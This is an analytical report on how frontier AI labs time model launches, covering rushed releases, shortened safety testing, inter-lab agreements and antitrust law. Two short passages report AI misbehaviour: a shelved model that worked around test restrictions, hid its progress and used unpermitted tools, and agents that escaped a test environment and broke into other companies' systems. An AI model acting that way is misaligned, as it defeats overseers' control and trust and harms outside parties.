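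Giving defenders a head start helped more. For Mythos Preview, the best policy in the main calculation was to give them the model 24 weeks before the public, which brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to the model, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

The 24 weeks are a rough guide at best. With one flaw instead of two, the typical answer was 12 weeks. The cost of delay is an assumption, and the success rates for attackers and defenders come from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The case for some head start is stronger, since having one came out best in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied those success rates.

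The bigger problem for launch timing is that the game has only one lab. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, but a rival's public release could end the defenders' head start at any time. As Commey notes, a private window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers get a substitute. If a rival would take five months on average to release a comparable model, and is equally likely to do so on any day, defenders have about a 33% chance of getting a full 24-week window and a 58% chance of getting a full 12-week window.

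Labs can also launch at the same time without contacting each other. Once a rival has released a comparable model to everyone, keeping its own model restricted protects hardly anybody and still costs a lab money, so the lab might open it the same week.

### Do launches take users from rivals?

In the two-lab game, the lab that waits gets only 8 because its rival wins customers in the meantime. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, offers some evidence against this. It uses the market research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of how many people used seven AI assistants on their phones between May 2023 and December 2025. The consultancy Charles River Associates hosts the article, which is written for executives.

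Cohen and colleagues tracked 15 launches and found that the total number of daily users of AI assistants rose after every one, by an average of 13.7% within 30 days. ChatGPT gained users after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. They concluded that launches expand the market and take few users from other assistants.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the market was growing quickly anyway. Fifteen separate rises of 13.7% would have multiplied the number of users almost sevenfold, but the article reports only about threefold growth over the whole period. Many of the 30-day windows must therefore overlap, so the same new users count towards several launches. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say they can't show from their data that the launches caused the growth.

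A company can also lose potential users to a rival's launch while its own user numbers are rising. Google's three launches together raised its share of daily users by nearly three percentage points, and ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79% over the period. Some of Google's new users might have chosen ChatGPT if Google had launched nothing. The data leave out business contracts and programmers who pay by the token, which matter most for models like Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A programmer can often switch models by changing a line of code, whereas someone with months of saved conversations in a phone app has a reason to stay.

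If launches take few users from rivals, though, a lab that waited would get close to 12 in the two-lab game and have no reason to rush. Matching a rival's launch date might even be a mistake. If press coverage of a launch attracts new users, two launches a month apart should attract two waves of them, while two on the same day would share one.

A lab could still gain from matching a rival's launch date if the press would otherwise cover only the rival, or if business customers were about to choose a supplier. These gains may be small, but a lab gives up very little by moving a finished model's launch from Thursday to Tuesday, whereas finishing a model a month early means losing a month of testing. A lab that would never rush its research to keep up with a rival might therefore still change the day of a launch.

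## What documents and insiders say about launch decisions

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to people familiar with the decision. Labs may have moved up several launches, including this one, because of a rival, usually by days or weeks and once by 15 minutes. In each case the lab already had a trained model. Rushed launches are harder to prove than safety delays, because labs announce the delays openly, while the evidence of rushing comes mostly from unnamed sources.

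### What each kind of source is worth

Sworn testimony and court exhibits deserve the most weight, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can challenge the testimony. Internal memos come next because employees wrote them for colleagues, although outsiders often see only the few phrases a reporter quotes. Named executives stake their reputations on what they say, but they also have a product to sell. Unnamed sources can be franker, but readers can't judge how much they saw or what they wanted. Inference from dates alone is the weakest evidence.

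The most detailed court record comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury in Oakland, California, found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Former executives and directors testified about how the company released its products. Their testimony was limited to what they knew, and several said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had kept information from them.

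### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

Reuters has the most direct account of why ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Four unnamed people told the agency that when OpenAI heard Anthropic was building a chatbot, Altman immediately told staff to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT launched two weeks after that order, according to the Reuters story carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

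The New York Times had reported much the same in February 2023. It said that the order came in mid-November, 13 days before the launch, and that some executives feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with chatbots for trying it out. The rumour may therefore have brought OpenAI's first popular chatbot forward by a few months, although with an older model. The reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two accounts support each other less than independent ones would.

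Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

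That is consistent with a hurried decision by a few people, but also with a launch that management thought too minor to take to the board, and OpenAI did present ChatGPT as a research preview. No one explains in the quoted testimony why OpenAI chose that date, so the claim about Anthropic still rests on unnamed sources.

Two weeks was enough because most of the work was already done. OpenAI said in its launch post that ChatGPT was fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Similarly, Anthropic later wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. If the reports are right, OpenAI had hurried to beat a launch that came three and a half months after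 its own.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's I/O conference opened. Google had announced the conference date about two months earlier, so OpenAI had time to plan around it.

Citing unnamed sources, The Wall Street Journal reported that September that OpenAI's executives had wanted to present the model before the conference to draw attention away from Google. The parents of a California teenager make a stronger claim in a lawsuit they filed in August 2025 after their child's suicide. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch to 13 May when he learned of Google's plans. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff has yet to prove, so it is much weaker evidence than testimony,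 even though both are court documents.

OpenAI's releases that week also suggest that it chose the date to suit the announcement more than the product. Customers could use GPT-4o for text and images immediately, but the fast spoken conversation that was the centrepiece of the presentation reached a small group of subscribers at the end of July and most paying users in late September. A lab can therefore make an announcement months earlier if it is willing to demonstrate something it can't yet supply.

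### The "code red" memo and GPT-5.2

On Monday 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a leaked memo that the company was in a "code red". The Information and The Wall Street Journal both saw the memo, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites confirmation from unnamed people, one of whom described a call for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT.

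Altman wanted a faster and more reliable chatbot that answered a wider range of questions and adapted better to each user. OpenAI would put off other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, to free up people for this work. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025). The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's plans. At least some of the delays were short, since OpenAI was bringing advertising to free users by early February.

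GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, ten days after Altman's memo and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Many people saw it as OpenAI's answer to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rejected that reading and said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on the model for many months, and test customers, including the note-taking company Notion and the legal start-up Harvey, had been using it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that OpenAI must therefore have completed the model before the memo.

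If "several weeks" means at least three, the testers had GPT-5.2 by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, so OpenAI could not have trained it in response to Google's model. OpenAI could still have improved GPT-5.2 after the first testers got it, and could have moved the launch date.

Citing unnamed sources, The Verge reported before the launch that OpenAI had originally planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December. The personal blog jitendra.co also puts the original date in late December. If that is right, OpenAI moved the launch forward by three weeks at most. Simo's denial is about why the model launched that week, and doesn't quite rule out an earlier change of date. A company also has a commercial reason to deny that it rushed out a product in response to a rival.

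Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives had called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", and that OpenAI had shifted its strategy towards business customers as a result. Such a reaction takes months to show up in products, and it leads competitors to work on the same things but not necessarily to launch them on the same day.

### Fifteen minutes on 5 February 2026

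Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same Thursday, but accounts differ on how far apart the launches were. OODA Loop wrote that OpenAI timed its announcement for the exact moment of Anthropic's, though it also got the day of the week wrong. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) described the launches as minutes apart, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) called them near-simultaneous.

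ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex* reports more specifically that both companies had planned to launch at the same time on the same day, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This would explain the other accounts, since the launches were planned for the same time but happened minutes apart. But ForkLog names no source for this, so the exact interval and the reason for the change are uncertain.

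If Anthropic did bring its launch forward by 15 minutes, it very probably knew OpenAI's time, because there is little other reason for such a small change. Companies often brief reporters before an announcement on condition that they publish nothing until a set time. A reporter briefed by both labs would know both times, and an early customer of both might too. The move would also make it less likely that the labs had agreed on a time, since Anthropic would have broken the agreement.

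It is less clear why both companies had picked the same day. Latent Space's *OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026) argued that it could not be a coincidence, given how fiercely the two were competing. That is an inference from the dates, and the Super Bowl is a plausible common cause. Both companies had advertisements in the game, the most-watched television event in the United States, on the following Sunday, and OpenAI's was for its Codex coding app. Each therefore had a reason to give new visitors something new to try.

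If the two labs had independently chosen to launch on the Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday before the game, the chance of them picking the same day would be 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 150 if each could have picked any usable day in the year. If each had also chosen among the same three morning hours in California, the chance of them picking the same day and hour would be 1 in 9. The game can therefore account for most of the coincidence, and a reaction is needed to explain only the last 15 minutes.

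### When a lab held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship due in October. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese review of that week's AI news, describes the reasons given by Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI. The model was much better at complex reasoning but fell short on two safety measures: staying within what a user had authorised and telling the user clearly what it had done. When researchers blocked the normal way of completing a task in a test environment, the model tended to work around the restriction, hide its progress and try tools it had no permission to use.

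OpenAI opened its conference on 29 September as planned and presented an always-on agent called Dots and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the shelved model at coding and operating a computer. OpenAI kept the date and changed the product, whereas a lab hurrying to match a rival launches its planned product earlier.

OpenAI decided to wait despite competitive pressure. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 a week earlier, and some of Google's partners were about to get Gemini 4 Argon. A named executive's explanation is better evidence than a rumour, although OpenAI benefits from looking careful. Waiting also carried fairly little risk, because OpenAI's existing GPT-6 Astra was still tied with Opus 5.5 at the top of Epoch AI's index. Releasing a flagship that hid its actions from business customers could have done OpenAI great harm. In the two-lab game from economic theory, this is a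 case where the expected loss from launching early is larger than the most a lab could lose to a rival by waiting.

OpenAI intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived about a week after Anthropic's launch on 9 November. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on the intended October date.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for a different reason: to give defenders a head start against attackers. It kept the model restricted even after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 that spring. It could compete for ordinary customers with these second-best models, which made it easier to hold back its best one.

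Anthropic has since made this a regular arrangement. It sells the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos, with fewer restrictions for approved organisations. This lets a lab launch on time even when it thinks some of a model's abilities are too dangerous for the public.

### Less time for testing

Labs can launch sooner by spending less time on testing, and the best evidence that competition leads them to do so concerns OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

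After speaking to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had recently been given days to assess new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The sources blamed competition for the shorter testing periods. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

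The reply is partly right, because software tests run faster on more chips. OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6 was about a month of work for a thousand A100 chips, so 10,000 could do it in about three days. Days spent testing are therefore a poor measure of how much testing a lab does. But extra chips help less when a person has to think of an attack that nobody has tried, the sort of work that took two months with GPT-4.

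Two former employees testified under oath about OpenAI models skipping the company's safety review or being released before it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly said the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, described Microsoft releasing GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

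In the reported testimony, neither witness linked these episodes to a particular competitor's launch date. Microsoft made the India release, so it is better evidence that OpenAI did not fully control its partner than that OpenAI was racing.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) describes an allegation that the company endangered the public. The suit could eventually bring internal schedules and test results before a court, but until then it provides no new evidence about launch dates.

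OpenAI has generally said that it doesn't trade safety for speed. At the launch of GPT-5.2, Simo said that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. The best evidence for this claim is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, while the strongest evidence against it comes from the accounts of GPT-4o. The two cases are more than two years apart, so OpenAI could have traded safety for speed with GPT-4o but not with Astra.

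### How a lab finds out about a rival's plans

A lab needs some warning to react before a rival launches, and warnings are common. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes a network of accounts on X that look for unreleased models in software code and in the responses some users get. One leak suggested that Anthropic was testing the successor to Fable 5 on some customers' accounts. The rumours are often noisy and sometimes wrong.

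In November 2026, leaks gave anyone at OpenAI who followed them about a week's notice of an Anthropic launch. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published on 2 November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported two leaks from the same weekend. A customer's bill showed that OpenAI's unannounced GPT-6.2 Astra had handled 19.8% of that customer's requests, and Anthropic's published code contained the name Claude Mythos 5.5. The version number was wrong, but Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

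Shared advisers are another possible source of information about a rival's plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired some of the same banks as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Three people told Reuters that executives at each company had pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans, and that some banks had set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the US regulator, and OpenAI followed a week later. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to go first. This reporting concerns share offerings rather than model launches, but it shows that the two companies look for information about each other's timing.

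### Government testers

Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements to give US government testers access to major new models before and after release. The testers, whose office is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, look for abilities that could threaten national security, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Labs can't provide a model for prerelease testing until it is nearly finished, so this testing happens in the last weeks before a launch, when the date is easiest to change.

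The government's influence on launch dates became much more visible in June 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a Trump administration crackdown on Anthropic over Mythos. Eight days after the article appeared, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The two events may be connected, but the only evidence is their timing.

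OpenAI said that wider access to GPT-5.6 would follow "in the coming weeks" (Latent Space, 2026), and it opened the model to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* noted that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 the same day. Nothing suggests that Meta timed its launch to match. A government request helped cause the overlap, since without it OpenAI might have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

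Whether a shared evaluator brings launches closer together depends on how many models it can test at once. If it spends two weeks on every model and can test several at once, every launch happens two weeks later and the gaps stay the same. If it can test only one model at a time, two labs that submit models on the same day will launch at least two weeks apart.

Launches bunch only if the evaluator clears models in batches. Suppose two labs each submit a model on a random working day in a ten-week period. They have a 1 in 50 chance of submitting on the same day. If officials announce decisions every second Friday, there are five decision days, and both models have a 1 in 5 chance of getting a decision on the same day. Labs that launch as soon as they can would then share a date ten times as often. A temporary hold on all powerful models would also bunch launches when the government lifted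 it.

There is no public evidence that American testers clear models in batches. But an evaluator that tests each model separately still knows several labs' schedules, as do private testers such as METR and the companies that try out new models for more than one lab. They could accidentally reveal a launch date, although doing so would risk their access.

### How far a launch can move

The table shows how far each launch date moved, or reportedly moved, and the best evidence for the size of the change.

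| Launch | Change of date | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Two weeks from order to launch; perhaps a few months earlier than planned | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o | From later in 2024 to May | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.2 | Up to three weeks earlier | Unnamed sources; an executive denied that the memo set the date |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 minutes earlier | A press report that names no source |
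| GPT-5.6 | Public launch 13 days after the preview | OpenAI's own statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; the replacement came about two to seven weeks after the original date | Named executive for the cancellation, launch dates for the delay |

The evidence for every case of a lab moving a launch earlier is weaker than the evidence for the delays. Labs readily explain that they waited for safety or because a government asked, but they have strong reasons not to disclose that they rushed. Labs may therefore move launches earlier more often than the public record shows.

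A lab can bring a launch forward only so far, because it must first finish training the model, run the minimum tests, set a price and find enough chips to serve customers. Suppose that training ends five weeks before the planned launch, that outside testing takes two weeks, and that preparing the servers and launch material takes three. If the testing and preparation run side by side, the lab can launch two weeks early. To launch three weeks early, it would have to start the preparation before training ends or do less of it. To launch four weeks early, it would also have to shorten the testing.

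A lab can bring a launch forward by several months only if it already has a usable model it hasn't released, as OpenAI did in 2022, or if it announces a product it can't yet deliver. For a model that has just finished training, two or three weeks is a more realistic limit, though delays have no such limit.

A lab with a finished model could often match a rival's launch date. OpenAI made eight main launches in the year to October 2026, and its five rivals in the launch calendar made 33. If each OpenAI model was ready two weeks before its launch, the chance that at least one rival launched during those two weeks was about 72%, assuming that the dates were independent. OpenAI could therefore have matched a rival's date with about six of its eight models. Its main launches are known to have shared a date with another lab's only twice, on 9 July and 22 September, or three times if the coding model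 of 5 February is counted, although some exact dates are missing. If OpenAI does hold models ready to respond to its rivals, it usually does not launch them on the same day as a rival.

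## Open agreements between labs, and how the law tells agreement from parallel conduct

Rival AI labs have joined or publicly backed at least six common efforts since 2023, mostly concerning safety research, outside inspection or requests for government help in slowing AI development. None sets a launch date, and neither their texts nor the testimony, leaks and lawsuits about launch decisions contain evidence that labs agreed on when to launch. An American court would not infer an agreement just because two labs launched on the same day, since rivals often have separate reasons to do the same thing.

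### What the labs have done together in public

| Date | Text and participants | What the participants undertook | Does it bind them? | Launch dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | Joint safety research; since 2025, sharing information about threats | Members signed the 2025 agreement, but can leave | Not covered |
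| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*: more than 1,000 employees | Nothing; they made a request to the US government | No | Not covered |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's essay and three rivals' replies | Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit outside evaluators | Public promises only | Not covered |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of safety controls, and regular meetings | No | Not covered |
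| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay and a post by OpenAI | Each lab described a delay of its own | Public promises only | Affected indirectly, through later training |
| 5 December 2026 | Joint statement on cryptography: Anthropic and OpenAI | Restricted access to findings, and new safeguards | Public promises only | Not covered |

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body for safety work. Its 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the members' models, and is the only text in the table that clearly commits rivals to share private information with each other. A competitor could also learn something about an unreleased model from a warning about a dangerous capability, but there is no sign that members have used the Forum to compare launch plans.

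Signatories of the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early copy had 1,171 names, and a later one had 1,386. Altman told reporters that OpenAI itself had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

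In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that the second would need industry-wide coordination, some forms of which were "legally challenging" without government support.

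*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay was published at 10am in New York. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30pm, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7pm that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, as quoted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Four leaders had therefore endorsed slower progress in a single day, but none had specified a speed, a date or a penalty, and the only specific promises, made by two of them, concerned inspection.

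President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

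Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the start had moved from November to January. At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks.

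Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule limits only the company's own research, so Anthropic could launch the model to customers during the wait.

OpenAI published its own post a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had taken a similar step with its next flagship, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) says the same passage refers to a pause in training earlier in the year, so the two delays may not have overlapped.

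The two companies also want different limits. Reece read Amodei as more worried about how fast AI improves, and Altman and Brockman as more worried about how far it gets ahead of people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want labs to agree on a limit on that lead. No such agreement exists yet. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and emphasised how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept one.

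The cryptography statement of 5 December is the only joint text in the table that came from Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Their models had found weaknesses in encryption methods, and The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

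The only arrangement that sets a notice period before launch came from the government. An executive order signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading labs met officials at the White House in early August and left with a voluntary framework. A notice period that is the same for every lab doesn't bring launches closer together, but a lab that hasn't given notice when a rival launches would have to wait a month to release a model in response.

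### Parallel conduct is not enough

The main American law against collusion is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company acting alone can't break it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, therefore sees little antitrust risk if a lab stops work on its own, but a serious risk if labs promise each other to stop. Most disputes are about companies that behave alike when nobody has found an agreement between them.

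One of the leading cases, *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), concerned release dates. A cinema in a Baltimore suburb wanted to show new films as early as the downtown cinemas did, and every major distributor refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Each distributor had a business reason to refuse, because the suburban cinema drew its audience from an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's and could give a new film less publicity. The Court said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of an agreement.

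In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers sued the regional companies that had emerged from the old AT&T monopoly. The companies had stayed out of one another's territories and resisted new competitors in similar ways, and one chief executive had said that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court found the complaint inadequate because these facts were as consistent with separate decisions as with an agreement. Each former monopolist might prefer to stay in its own territory and expect its neighbours to do the same.

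*Twombly* matters so much because it sets the test a case must pass at its first stage, before plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents. *Theatre Enterprises*, by contrast, had already gone to trial. The best evidence about launch dates is in the labs' own messages, but plaintiffs would need enough facts from outside the labs to make an agreement plausible before they could read those messages.

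Lawyers call these further facts "plus factors". Courts commonly look for a motive to conspire, behaviour that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, and signs that the companies communicated. The *Twombly* opinion, borrowing from a legal treatise, treats parallel behaviour as suspicious if it probably wouldn't result from chance, from "independent responses to common stimuli", or from companies watching each other without any understanding in advance. A plaintiff suing AI labs would therefore have to make chance, common causes and reaction to rivals look unlikely. The opinion's example of suspicious conduct is several competitors making the same complex and unprecedented change to their pricing at the same moment, for no visible reason other than an agreement.

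Plaintiffs can prove an agreement without a signed document or a recorded conversation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films and to ban double features. The letter named all eight, so each knew that the others had received the same proposal. The distributors largely complied, although any that did so alone risked losing business. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from these facts.

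A more recent decision, from 2015, is less helpful to plaintiffs and binds the federal trial courts in California. Customers alleged that guitar makers had agreed to restrict advertised discounts. The makers had adopted similar policies, belonged to the same trade association and attended its meetings. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because the makers had adopted the policies over several years. It also held that attending meetings where competitors could have conspired does not suggest that they did. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum would therefore add little to a case against the labs.

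### What would make two launches suspicious

The table applies these rules to launches.

| Fact | How far it suggests an agreement | How it could arise without one |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs launch on the same day | Hardly at all | Chance, favoured weekdays, an event such as the Super Bowl |
| The second lab launches within an hour | Slightly | It had a finished model and saw the rival's announcement |
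| Both labs charge the same price | Slightly | Price lists are public |
| A lab leaves a finished, safe model unsold until a rival is ready | Considerably, if it loses money by waiting | A shortage of chips, a government review |
| Both labs abandon their planned dates and pick the same new one | Considerably | A government hold, a failure at a shared supplier |
| Staff at the two labs discuss dates before either launches | Strongly | The labs are preparing a joint product or a joint safety warning |

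Most known facts about the labs' closest launches belong in the first three rows. If Anthropic and OpenAI set their schedules independently, at their recent pace and with 150 usable days a year, they would launch on the same day at least once in about 38% of years. Even if an agreement to match dates were certain to produce a same-day launch, seeing one would multiply the odds of an agreement by only 2.6. That would raise a 1% suspicion to less than 3%.

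It is also hard to see why two labs would arrange to launch on the same day, since they would have to share the attention. They would gain more by agreeing to launch later, as in the two-lab game where both do better by waiting, or by agreeing to keep their launches apart. A successful agreement of this kind would produce fewer same-day launches than chance would, and longer gaps between launches. The film distributors in the 1954 case weren't accused of releasing all their films at once. An investigator looking for collusion among AI labs should probably worry more about an unexplained month without launches than about the launches on 22 September.

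An agreement only to launch on the same date might not restrain trade. If both models were ready and neither lab waited, customers would get both as soon as they would have anyway. The agreement becomes harmful once one lab holds back a finished model to suit the other.

### The class action of 18 September 2026

Four subscribers made the first known attempt to prove an agreement between the frontier labs. They sued in federal court in northern California on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California.

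The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make a subscription worth less than it would be under competition. They do not allege that the companies matched their launches. According to the complaint, the coordination began to take shape with the July petition, and most of it took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

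*Interstate Circuit* is probably their best precedent. Amodei proposed a common plan in front of the whole industry, and each rival that replied could see the earlier replies. The July petition also helps their case, because its signatories wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If so, slowing down alone would be against a lab's interest, which is a classic plus factor. In June, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that everyone could verify it. A lawyer could present that statement as an offer and the September replies as acceptance.

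The evidence for an agreement is weakest on what the rivals accepted. They said publicly that the industry should change, which falls some way short of agreeing to change it. The film distributors in the 1939 case imposed the terms in the letter, whereas Musk replied with a short endorsement and Hassabis left the details open. Altman made a specific promise to admit evaluators, but a lab can do that without slowing development.

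None of the four companies had commented when Huamani's article appeared the day after the filing. No later report of a formal defence, a ruling or a settlement has come to light, so the case appears to be at an early stage. The companies are likely to argue that their July petition is lawful because it is addressed to the government. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. As evidence that they compete, the companies can also cite the new models and price cuts that Anthropic and OpenAI released four days after the subscribers sued, though the cuts applied to developers, not subscribers.

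On 30 November, two of the defendants disclosed within hours of each other that they had delayed their next models. This may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it is closer to a restriction of output than anything the two companies said in September. Each company has its own explanation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. OpenAI had paused training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems. Under *Twombly*, a judge would ask whether those reasons explain the delays as well as an agreement would.

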